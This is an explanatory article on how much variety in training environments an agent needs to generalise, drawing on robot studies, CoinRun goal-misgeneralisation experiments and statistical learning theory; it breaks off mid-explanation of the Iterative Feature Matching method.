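# How much variety in training data an agent needs to generalise, and how to tell that it has

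## What it means for an agent to generalise to new conditions

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards some goal, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot that tidies a kitchen, or a language model that operates a firm's booking software. Developers train agents in a limited number of settings but want to use them in others. An agent generalises to the extent that its competence carries over to settings it did not encounter in training.

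Suppose a company teaches a robot to clear tables using demonstrations recorded in volunteers' homes, then sends it to a home where nobody has recorded anything. The table there is higher, the plates are glass, and the sink is on the other side of the room. Companies have already tried something similar. Sunday, a maker of household robots, announced in *ACT-1* (2025) that its robot had cleared dining tables and loaded dishwashers in Airbnb homes absent from its training, using a 3D map of each home to navigate. The company gave no success rates. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a fuller trial of a robot controller trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with a great deal of other material. In three real homes outside that set, the controller succeeded fairly consistently at jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in the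 laundry basket.

A developer who hopes for the same result needs to know how many homes the training must cover, and how different they must be from one another, for the skill to carry over. The developer, or the robot itself, must also be able to judge whether the skill has carried over.

### Environments, tasks and policies

An environment is a setting in which the agent acts, such as a game level, a home or a software system. A task is what the agent has to achieve there. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines environments and tasks more precisely for robots. Its environment consists of the possible states of the world, the camera images those states produce, the actions the robot can take, the instructions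 people may give it, and the function that turns a state and an action into the next state. A task adds a distribution of starting states, one instruction in words, and a test that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Researchers use the contextual Markov decision process to reason about many environments at once. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopted it as the field's common framework. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice. The world is in some state, the agent acts, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step yields a reward, a number the agent is trained to make large. The contextual version adds a variable c, the context, which represents everything that distinguishes one environment from another. In a game, c may be the random seed from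 which the program builds a level. For the table-clearing robot, it is the home, with its floor plan, crockery and lighting. The context stays fixed during an episode (one attempt at the task) and can change only between episodes.

Performance then takes three steps to define. A context c comes up with probability p(c). The agent follows its policy π in that context, and R(π, c) is the total reward it can expect there. Averaging over contexts gives

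J(π; p) = the mean of R(π, c), with each context c weighted by p(c).

If the reward is 1 for a cleared table and 0 otherwise, J is simply the success rate.

A policy's performance is defined only over some distribution of contexts, which is the p in that formula. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the company Sunday, reports that a later robot succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts to fold laundry in unfamiliar rooms. The company ran the evaluation itself and says it covered items such as T-shirts, trousers and blouses, but not socks or underwear. It also points out that 99.1% on one garment in one familiar room would be a very different claim.

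The training distribution, p_train, is the range of environments and tasks from which the training data come, with how often each occurs. Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates, shows how it can differ from the distribution of interest. Under the standard protocol an agent trains on 200 fixed levels, so p_train gives each of those 200 the same weight, while the test distribution p_test covers every level that the program can produce. The agent gets no further training in the new levels, which makes the test zero-shot. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two results:

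gap = J(π; p_train) − J(π; p_test).

In Sunday's trials, a laundry robot that had skipped the preliminary training on sensor recordings of people succeeded 96% of the time in the settings used in its final training stage and 14% of the time in other settings, a gap of 82 points. With all the preliminary training, the robot succeeded 100% of the time in both.

A gap of zero does not by itself show that an agent generalises. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random is also likely to have no gap, since it does equally badly everywhere, and that the test environments may be easier than the training ones. They recommend performance in unseen environments as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. Small samples can also hide failures. Each of the laundry percentages comes from 50 trials, and a robot that fails one time in 30 would still have nearly a one in five chance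 of completing 50 trials without a failure.

### Three degrees of novelty

A home can be new to the robot in very different senses.

The mildest kind of new condition is a **new sample** from the same process that generated the training set, such as an unseen level from the same program or an unseen flat in the same housing estate.

A condition can also be a **new value or combination** of values on known axes of variation, which are the respects in which environments differ, such as lighting or table height. If the training tables were 70 or 80 centimetres high, the robot must interpolate to handle a 75-centimetre table and extrapolate to handle a 110-centimetre bar counter. A combination can be new even if each value is familiar, such as a high table in a dim room when every high table in training stood in a bright room. Kirk and colleagues treat such unseen combinations as a separate kind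 of test.

The most demanding condition is a **new kind of environment**, with different rules or a different interface. These can change the available actions, their effects, or what the agent observes. One example is a robot controller that has to operate an unfamiliar body. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) reports 0% for the earlier state of the art and 52% for its own model on robot bodies absent from training.

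These degrees depend on how the test differs from the agent's training, so the same test can fall under different degrees for different agents. Gao and colleagues list a new robot arm or gripper as one of 22 axes, alongside lighting and camera position. A new arm may be little more than a new sample for a controller trained on thirty different arms, but it is a new set of rules for a controller trained on only one.

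An agent can do well on new samples from its training distribution and still do badly outside it. In a small demonstration, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to fetch a reward in a square room, always placing the reward in the southern quadrant (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, 2020). The agent collected the reward with probability 0.965 on new samples from that distribution. When they moved the reward to the northern quadrant, the probability fell to 0.230, a weakness that more tests in the south would not have revealed.

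The failure can be starker in language-model agents, because their interface is made of words. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) took agents trained on recordings of a stronger model at work and changed only the names of the available actions. The tasks, the effects of each action and its written description stayed the same. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the familiar names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with meaningless symbols. The synonym score is the better evidence, because the symbols may have made the shop itself harder to use. GPT-5-mini, which had not had this training, also did much worse with symbols but scored about the same with synonyms. AgentLM-14b is also an old model, and the newer Qwen3-14B lost much less after similar training on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. It scored 55 with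 the familiar names, 44 with synonyms and 36 with symbols. The problem has not gone away, though. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) gives the example of a weather agent, trained on a single interface, that fails when its forecast tool is renamed.

### Quantity, diversity and the unit of counting

Quantity is the number of episodes, so a thousand demonstrations in one kitchen and twenty in each of fifty kitchens are the same quantity of data. They differ in diversity, which is how many distinct values the training contexts cover on each axis of variation and how widely those values are spread.

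In the single kitchen, the sink is always to the left of the table, so "carry the plates left" works exactly as well for the robot as "carry the plates to the sink". Left is a spurious feature, one that goes with success in training but not in general. Across fifty kitchens, some sinks are on the right, so the leftward rule sometimes fails during training, which discourages the robot from using it. Fifty copies of the same kitchen would not have this effect, so how much the kitchens differ matters as well as how many there are. Variety can also make a skill harder to learn. If each kitchen needs a different awkward grasp, twenty demonstrations may be too few to teach one.

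Black and colleagues tested the effect of variety separately from the amount of data. They trained versions of their controller on data from 3 to 104 locations, giving every version the same number of unique samples. Average performance in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes themselves. Since the amount of data did not change, the variety of locations probably explains the improvement.

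The figure of about 100 homes applies only to a household robot that also trains on a large amount of other data. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from outside those homes, including from other robots, laboratory recordings and images from the web. Versions trained without this material did significantly worse, even the one that had trained on the test homes.

The number of conditions an agent has trained in also depends on what counts as a separate condition. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulator for training household robots, defines a kitchen scene as a layout (the floor plan) combined with a style (the fixtures, appliances and textures). Its training portion offers thousands of scenes, built on 50 layouts that its developers modelled on real homes. The number of layouts matters more than the number of scenes when a robot has to find its way round a new kitchen, while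 the number of styles matters most when it has to cope with unfamiliar wall tiles.

The count also depends on how "environment" is defined. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules and treats goals and starting conditions as part of the task. It therefore distinguishes collecting more runs of the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. On a strict reading, fifty kitchens with the same robot and physics would be one environment with many tasks, but they are fifty environments in the ordinary sense of complete settings. Either usage is acceptable, but answering a "how many" question requires specifying whether the unit is levels, homes, objects, tasks or domains.

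### Why training data alone cannot settle the matter

However many homes the company records, the recordings do not determine what the robot should do in the next one. Suppose there are two possible worlds in which every training home is identical, and the next home has a kind of cupboard the robot has never seen. In one world, pulling the cupboard door opens it. In the other, pulling it breaks the hinge, although the door looks the same in both. Because the training data are also the same, the same learning method produces the same policy in both worlds, and the robot's first attempt on the door must go wrong in one of them. Recording more homes reduces the number of such cases, but no finite set eliminates them. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally, without a formal proof, that one can easily construct problems in which generalisation to new contexts is impossible without strong prior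 knowledge of those contexts.

The same difficulty can arise in a simple maze. In another demonstration, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in T-shaped mazes with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass, so "go to the pill" and "go by the floor" both fit the training data perfectly. The agent collected the pill almost every time. When the experimenters varied the pill's position independently of the floor, the agent found it only about half the time, because it had learned to go by the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position, went to the pill regardless of the floor.

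A developer has to assume some relation between training and test conditions. The most common assumption is that both sets of environments come from the same generator, as in Procgen. A developer may instead assume that certain features, such as the colour of the walls, never affect the right action, or that the world consists of parts which behave the same way in new arrangements. People who train robots in simulation often vary the simulated world widely, hoping that reality will fall near the range they covered. Any of these assumptions can be false. A company that records training data only in city flats and sells its robots for use in farmhouses has assumed, whether or not anyone wrote it down, that farmhouses do not differ from flats in any way that affects the robot's performance.

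The developer therefore first decides which axes must vary, and then how many homes to train in. They estimate how much variety is enough from theory, from what earlier agents needed and from a pilot study, and check whether the model is learning a general method or only memorising the training tasks. If there is money for only a few more environments, they choose which ones to add. They then test the agent in held-out environments, estimate its performance in places where they can't test it, and monitor its competence once it is at work.

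## Deciding what has to vary in training

The first features to vary are those that stay fixed in training but will change in use. An agent can learn to rely on anything that never changes in training, instead of learning what the developer intended.

### Features that always occur together

Variety in training helps only where it makes the rules an agent could learn lead to different behaviour. Adding kitchens with the sink on the right discourages a robot from always carrying plates to the left, but it may leave another spurious feature in place. If every sink is also under a window, a robot that heads for the window earns its reward whichever side the sink is on.

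When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its network and training method to favour some rules over others. The favoured rule may not be the one the developer intended. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze. They then put it in mazes that held a red gem and a yellow star. The agent almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. This would be a mistake if the developer wanted the agent to collect gems, but in the training mazes, going to yellow things and going to gems had always earned the same reward.

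Two features can mislead an agent even when the link between them in training is imperfect. In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses them up opening chests, and only the chests carry a reward. The training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was nearly always a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Training had varied the positions of the keys and chests from level to level, but not the ratio between them.

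### The coin at the end of the level

Several groups have repeated one experiment from the same paper, in which Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of the Procgen game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. The obstacles varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end.

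They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, picking up the coin only when they bumped into it by chance. They could still jump gaps and dodge enemies in levels they had never seen. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

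A later version of the paper, from 2022, looked more closely at what the agents were pursuing. When the experimenters made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the end". The critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates near the end wall. Its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was in view.

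The experimenters also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed at random. They counted runs where the agent died or got stuck separately from runs where it reached the end of the level without the coin. Missing the coin in this way became rarer as the share of random placements rose. The paper gives the rates only as a plot, which shows that 2% cut these failures to roughly a third. If the agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels with the coin placed at random.

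Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization* by moving the coin a shorter distance but in every level. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. In training, the coin only had to be away from the end often enough that the agent would miss some reward by running there.

The raw score can make this kind of failure look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the standard way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, and the experimenters saw it jumping against the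 right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Armstrong's team, at the company Aligned AI, was promoting its own proprietary remedy. The method collects experience without reward from some of the new levels and works out two goals that would both fit the training data. A person then chooses between them. After that one choice and some further training, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This could be useful where a developer can't vary the axis in training but can collect unlabelled experience from where the agent will be used.

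### How often the features must come apart

A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong rule. Suppose that a fraction α of the training levels separates the coin from the right-hand end, and that the maximum reward per level is 1. An agent that always runs right loses reward only in those levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.001, the agent loses at most a thousandth of the available reward by following the wrong rule. Training rarely gets close enough to the optimum for such a small difference to be sure to matter.

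Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how large the fraction had to be in three simulated mazes. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a game of keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that separated the true goal from the substitute, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

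Agents trained on levels drawn at random from this mixture kept pursuing the wrong goal in the corner maze and the keys-and-chests maze until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% made a large difference. These results suggest that a percentage found on one problem can't safely be applied to another. Much longer training helped slightly in the dish maze, but not enough to replace adding more of the right levels.

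The required share also depends on how the developer picks levels for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got correct behaviour in the corner maze with a share of 1% by concentrating training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. This method needs a correct reward in the rare levels and a generator that can produce them, but the developer doesn't need to know in advance which wrong goal the agent will learn.

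### More values on an axis

The number of different values an axis takes also matters. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (Del Rio et al., 2025) tests this in a model that fills in missing words in descriptions of pictures, such as "small red metal cube". The model is not an agent, but the experiment cleanly separates variety from quantity. The pictures show cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the training set leaves out certain combinations of shape and colour. The model then has to name the shape of an object in one of the missing combinations.

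With 8 colours in training, the model named the shape correctly 99.6% of the time for familiar combinations and 0.6% of the time for unseen ones. It was probably inferring the shape from the colour, which worked in training but was almost always wrong in the test. If it had simply failed to learn about shape and guessed among the three options, it would have been right about a third of the time.

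Training on more colours improved the model's score on unseen combinations, but training on more pictures or using a larger network did not. The model scored 2.1% on these combinations with an eighth of the 8-colour training set and 0.6% with the full set. The score stayed between 0 and 0.6% as the width of the network's layers went from 32 to 256.

| Colours in training | Shape correct, familiar combinations | Shape correct, unseen combinations |
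|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

A model trained on a quarter of the data in the 216-colour set reached 81.0% on unseen combinations, far more than the model trained on the full 8-colour set. Training on an eighth of the data gave only 43.3%, so quantity matters even when the data is varied.

The improvement in naming shapes came from varying colour. Similarly, a robot learning to recognise cups needs examples of the same kinds of cup in more colours, on more surfaces and beside more kinds of object, rather than just more cups. The table also shows that small trials can mislead. Going from 8 colours to 27 more than tripled the variety but gained less than one percentage point, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that colour made no difference.

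Simple substitutes for real variety also have limits. Randomly shifting the hue of the colours during training raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 48.5% to as much as 63.8% with 64 colours, but accuracy stayed below 1% with 8.

### Changes of appearance and changes of action

Some axes of variation change only what the agent sees, and others also change what it has to do. Even among the visual ones, some are much harder than others. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) ranked such axes for robots that learn from demonstrations, and found new camera positions the hardest and new backgrounds the easiest. This makes sense, because moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, and so how what the robot sees relates to how it must move, while a new background doesn't. The ranking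 predates the large pre-trained controllers that developers now start from, so it can guide what to check but doesn't measure how much performance today's robots would lose.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared varying the scene with varying the object. They took a version of π0.5, the controller from the study of 100 homes, and trained it further in simulation to pick up household objects. Each task was one object in one domestic scene. A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object usually requires a different grasp.

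The training sets ranged from 1 task to 144, with the largest placing each of 12 objects in 12 scenes. Every set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones, and the controller started with a success rate of about 30% on each set, so the larger sets were not easier. The robot practised for ten rounds, attempting every task 20 times in each round.

The experimenters compared three ways of learning from this practice. Filtered fine-tuning keeps the successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic, which scores possible actions by the reward likely to follow. The policy proposes 32 actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. OGPO also trains a critic, but uses its scores to change the policy.

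Practice on a single task made the robot worse with unseen objects and gave it at most modest gains in unseen scenes. As the number of tasks grew, the two methods with a critic began to generalise. At best, they beat the original controller by 58 percentage points with familiar objects in new scenes and by 39 points with new objects. Filtered fine-tuning gained much less. With 64 training tasks, using it on the whole network left the robot 10.6 points worse than the original controller on unseen objects. Whether task variety helped or harmed the robot therefore depended on the training method.

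In those sets the numbers of objects and scenes rose together. To separate their effects, Korniak and colleagues trained some robots on a box in up to 16 scenes, and others on up to eight objects with one scene each. With OGPO, adding objects eventually made the robot outperform the original controller on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. Adding scenes helped in unseen scenes but hardly helped with unseen objects, even with 16 scenes.

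Scene variety still matters. With eight training tasks in each case, adding scenes worked better than adding objects by 6.6 points in unseen scenes, and adding objects worked better by 9.4 points on unseen objects. The comparison may not fully separate the two, however. If each new object came with its own scene, adding objects also added scenes, which could partly explain why it helped in unseen scenes as well as on unseen objects.

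The number of training objects mattered less than whether any of them needed a grasp similar to the test object's. With OGPO, the robot got much better at picking up forks and knives when the training set grew from one task to four. The larger set included spatulas, which call for a similar movement. Success on forks and knives had levelled off by 64 tasks, and the objects added after that were not much like either. With best-of-N sampling, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly when the largest set added soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers. OGPO's success on the same bottles rose only from 9% to 12%, so a good choice of objects did not help every method equally.

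A small trial could have misled the experimenters here too. With best-of-N sampling, robots trained on one or four objects did worse on unseen objects than the original controller, and only those trained on eight did better.

The gains also did not extend to tasks that differed too much from the training tasks. On LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks, unseen tasks often differ from the training ones in layout, movements and goals all at once. With up to 64 training tasks, neither filtered fine-tuning nor best-of-N sampling improved performance on the unseen tasks. All these results come from simulation, and from a controller that could already do some of each task before practice began.

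They do help interpret the earlier finding that π0.5 improved as its training covered more homes. A new home usually has different crockery, cupboards and furniture as well as different walls and lighting. A company that measured variety by the number of homes but took the same plates to each one would lose much of it.

### From a list of differences to a training plan

A developer can start by listing every way in which the places where the agent will be used may differ from one another or from the training environments. The 22 axes that Gao and colleagues list for robots are a reasonable starting point, but the list should also include details specific to the job, such as which side the sink is on and whether there is anything on the table that the robot should leave there. People who know those places will think of differences that the engineers miss.

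The next step is to write down which values each axis takes in the training data. For the table-clearing robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Axis | Training homes | Customers' homes | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side the sink is on | Always left | Either | Changes where the plates go |
| Window above the sink | Always | Sometimes | None, but it could stand in for the sink |
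| Material of the plates | China | China, glass, paper | Changes the grip |
| Colour of the walls | Many colours | Many colours | None |

The axes to mark are those that stay constant in training but vary in use. Which side the sink is on comes first here, because it changes the right action and "go left" is an easy rule to learn. The window is next, because in training it always indicates where the sink is, though it doesn't affect what the robot should do. The plates also need to vary, and some should require a different grip, not just have a different pattern. The walls are a lower priority.

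Axes can also vary and still be correlated, which a list of values for each axis won't show. In the T-shaped mazes that Déletang and colleagues used, the floor and the pill's position both varied, but two of the four combinations never occurred, which only a table of combinations would have revealed. Twenty-two axes make 231 pairs, a lot to check by hand, so it is more practical to start by comparing each axis with whatever earns the reward, such as the position of the sink or the coin. If a feature predicts the reward, it is the one the agent is most likely to learn instead of what earns the reward.

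The developer then breaks these links by setting the features independently. In a simulator this may take only a few lines of code, while in real homes it may mean moving furniture or recruiting different volunteers. Results from the mazes and CoinRun suggest making the features conflict in at least several per cent of training episodes to start with, then testing the agent in environments where they always conflict. If it still follows the wrong feature, the share of conflicting episodes was too small, or the axis had too few values.

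No procedure guarantees a complete list, so it helps to know what a missed axis looks like. Held-out environments won't reveal it if they come from the same source as the training ones, because they share the same coincidence. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents with the wrong goal still scored highly in levels where the two goals agreed. Where the goals differed, the agents scored highly on the wrong one. Testers who record only success or failure will miss this pattern, so they should also record what the agent did instead. A robot that lacks the skill to clear a table drops plates or gets stuck, while one that learned "left" in place of "sink" carries every plate smoothly to the left of the table and lets go of it over the floor.

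## What theory says about the number of environments needed

Statistical theory gives a definite number of environments to collect when the developer draws each training environment independently from the same distribution as the environments the agent will meet. For a household robot, this means choosing the training homes at random from all the homes where the robot will work.

### New environments from the same distribution

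Suppose a policy is already fixed and attempts its task once in each of n homes, scoring between 0 and 1 each time. The average score estimates J, the policy's performance over all homes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that this estimate is wrong by more than a margin ε:

probability of an error above ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Training complicates matters because it picks a policy for doing well in those same homes, and the winner may just have been lucky. To be safe, the estimate has to be accurate for every policy that training could have picked. Let P be the set of candidates, listed before anyone sees the homes, and |P| the number of policies in it. The probability that the estimate is off by more than ε for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|P| exp(−2nε²). Requiring this sum to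 be no more than δ, the acceptable risk of a misleading result, and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2|P|/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the developer needs 738 training homes to be 95% sure that a fixed policy's performance in those homes is within five percentage points of its performance in all homes. If the developer chooses among a million policies, the number rises to about 3,500.

| Candidate policies | Homes needed, within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
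|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 | 18,445 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | 3,501 | 87,522 |
| Every setting of a network with a million 16-bit parameters | 555 million | 2.2 billion | 55 billion |

The n in the formula counts environments, not episodes. Suppose a robot always succeeds in 80% of homes and always fails in the other 20%, which have a type of dishwasher it can't open. If the company records attempts in ten randomly chosen homes, there is about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) that none of them has that dishwasher. Recording a thousand attempts in each home wouldn't change that chance.

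For a fixed policy, the formula is a reasonable way to decide the size of a final test. It gives 738 homes, about twice the 384 that the usual approximation for a pass-or-fail test gives in the worst case. It is much less useful for deciding how many homes to train on, as the last row of the table shows. The π0.5 controller worked fairly well in new homes after training in about 100, along with a lot of other data. The formula gives a much larger number because it has to hold for every possible distribution of homes and every policy the network could represent, including policies that memorise each home separately, which training may be very unlikely to produce.

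PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the first kind of waste. The developer chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, before looking at the training environments. Training then produces another distribution, Q, and the agent draws its policy from Q. The penalty depends on how far training has moved from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P₀), which is zero when the two are the same. With cost on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard form of the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

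average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training environments + √[(KL(Q‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 10 and δ is 0.01. The last term is then 0.097, so the developer can be 99% sure that the average failure rate in new environments is below 15%. With 100 environments, the term rises to 0.30. With 1,000 environments and a divergence of 1,000, it is 0.71, and the guarantee is nearly useless. A useful guarantee therefore depends heavily on a good prior, which the developer can get by training on separate data.

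*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied this framework to robots by training policies to minimise the bound itself. The method was tested in simulation on obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a small drone that flew through different arrangements of obstacles. The guarantee covers the average cost across new environments, so the robot may still do badly in some of them.

### Tasks that share a representation

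Learning can take less data if the tasks have something in common. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses a learner that uses several related tasks to find a restricted set of rules, then searches only that set when given a new task. In the paper's handwriting example, removing small rotations from an image helps with recognising every character, so the learner needs to discover this step only once.

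When a neural network learns the features, Baxter's upper bound on the number of examples per task grows in proportion to a + b/n. Here n is the number of tasks, a reflects the examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible features. The b term is divided by n because examples from all the tasks help the network learn the same features.

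The constants in the theorem are too large for planning. With ε and δ at 0.05, it requires about 520,000 tasks even if there is only one set of rules to choose from. The theorem is useful for showing how the requirement grows. Baxter also derives a limit on bad cases from the average loss. If the average loss on new tasks is at most 0.05, no more than one task in ten can have a loss of 0.5 or higher.

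More tasks help only if they differ in the right ways. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, worked out how in a model where every task uses the same k features of the input but gives them different weights. The learner sees T training tasks with n₁ examples each, then gets n₂ examples of a new task. When the features are linear functions of d raw inputs, the error on the new task is at most roughly

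kd/(n₁T) + k/n₂,

leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise level. Learning the new task from scratch gives an error of roughly d/n₂. With 1,000 raw inputs and 10 features, the second term is a hundredth of that.

The first term depends on the total number of training examples, n₁T, so more examples per task can replace more tasks here, but only because Du and colleagues assume that the training tasks are diverse. If the tasks are instead random draws from some distribution, in some cases the error cannot fall faster than 1/T, however many examples each task has.

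Their diversity condition starts by putting the tasks' weight vectors side by side in a matrix W, with k rows and T columns. For any direction in the space of features, one can add up the squares of how strongly each task uses it. The smallest total over all directions is the square of W's smallest singular value, σ_k(W)². The condition is

σ_k(W)² ≥ c·T/k,

where c is a fixed positive constant. If every weight vector has length 1, T/k is the total each direction would get if the tasks used them all equally. The condition therefore requires even the least-used direction to get a fixed fraction of an equal share.

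Suppose there are two features, an object's weight and how slippery it is. A thousand tasks depend only on weight, so each has the weight vector (1, 0). The total is 1,000 for weight and 0 for slipperiness, so the smallest singular value is zero. The learner can put anything in the second feature and still fit every task perfectly, and another thousand such tasks would teach it no more about slipperiness. If 500 tasks depended only on weight and 500 only on slipperiness, both totals would be 500, which is exactly T/k.

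A few tasks in the missing direction help, but not as much as an even split. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the idea of diversity beyond linear models. For linear models, their bound divides the error from learning the features by the smallest singular value of WWᵀ/T. That value is 0.5 when 500 tasks depend on each feature, but 0.01 when 990 depend on weight and 10 on slipperiness. That part of the bound is therefore 50 times larger for the uneven set, although both sets contain a thousand tasks.

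This fits the simulated grasping experiments of Korniak and colleagues, where a training object helped most if it needed a grasp similar to the test object's. But the theory is difficult to apply to robots for two reasons. First, it assumes the learner gets some examples of the new task, whereas a zero-shot robot gets none. Second, it restricts how the inputs can change. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume the same distribution of inputs in every task, and the linear result of Du and colleagues requires the training inputs to cover the directions in which the new inputs vary. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot trained on all the necessary kinds of grasp, but only in bright kitchens, will succeed in a dark one.

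### When spurious features change

If the new environments come from a different distribution, the agent has to avoid relying on spurious features that happened to work in training. Theorists have mostly studied this problem in classifiers. The usual training method, empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over the training data and uses any feature that helps. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. This is meant to rule out spurious features, because the best way to use them changes between environments.

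Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this method needs under the following assumptions:

- Each example has one of two labels, +1 or −1, in the same proportions everywhere.
- Given the label, the hidden features follow normal distributions. The distribution of the invariant features is the same in every environment, while the mean and spread of the other features can change.
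- The classifier sees a linear mixture of all these features, from which it could in principle recover each of them.
- The learner has unlimited examples from each training environment and knows which environment each example came from.

Let d be the number of spurious features, which can change between environments. With more than d training environments, the best solution under invariant risk minimisation uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. With d environments or fewer, the best solution also uses spurious features if the average feature values are linearly independent across environments. Invariant risk minimisation therefore needs at least 1,001 environments for a problem with 1,000 spurious features.

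The reason is that spurious features can vary separately while some combination of them stays constant. Suppose there are two, each with a spread of 1 in every environment. For examples labelled +1, they average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For examples labelled −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the two environments, but their sum averages 3 for one label and −3 for the other in both, so the method accepts the sum as invariant. A third environment with averages of 1 and −1 for examples labelled +1, and the reverse for −1, rules out the sum, because it averages zero there for both labels. No other combination stays constant across all three environments, so the method has to drop both features.

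If there are d spurious features, each new environment removes one way of combining them, and d + 1 environments remove them all. With fewer environments, a classifier that uses spurious features gets a lower training error than the intended one, so more training would not solve the problem. CoinRun had one obvious coincidence, and moving the coin in some levels was enough to break it. A camera image could contain thousands, which a developer usually can't count.

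The result is worse for non-linear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the intended one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and nearly satisfies the practical version of the method. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a classifier from ordinary training. If the link between the spurious features and the label is also reversed there, it can be wrong more than 90% of the time. A good score on the method's own test therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will generalise, unless the training environments come close to covering all the possible ones. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a classifier.

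Other assumptions lead to far fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) keeps the linear mixture, the normal distributions and the unlimited examples, but changes how the spurious features vary. Their covariance matrix, which describes how they spread and vary together, includes a random component drawn independently for each environment. The rest of the matrix can be anything up to a fixed size.

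The algorithm splits the training environments into small groups. It finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment in the first group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining combinations with a new group. A spurious combination might match across one group by chance, but it is unlikely to keep doing so in new ones. The algorithm must be given the number of invariant features, because it stops when only that many remain.

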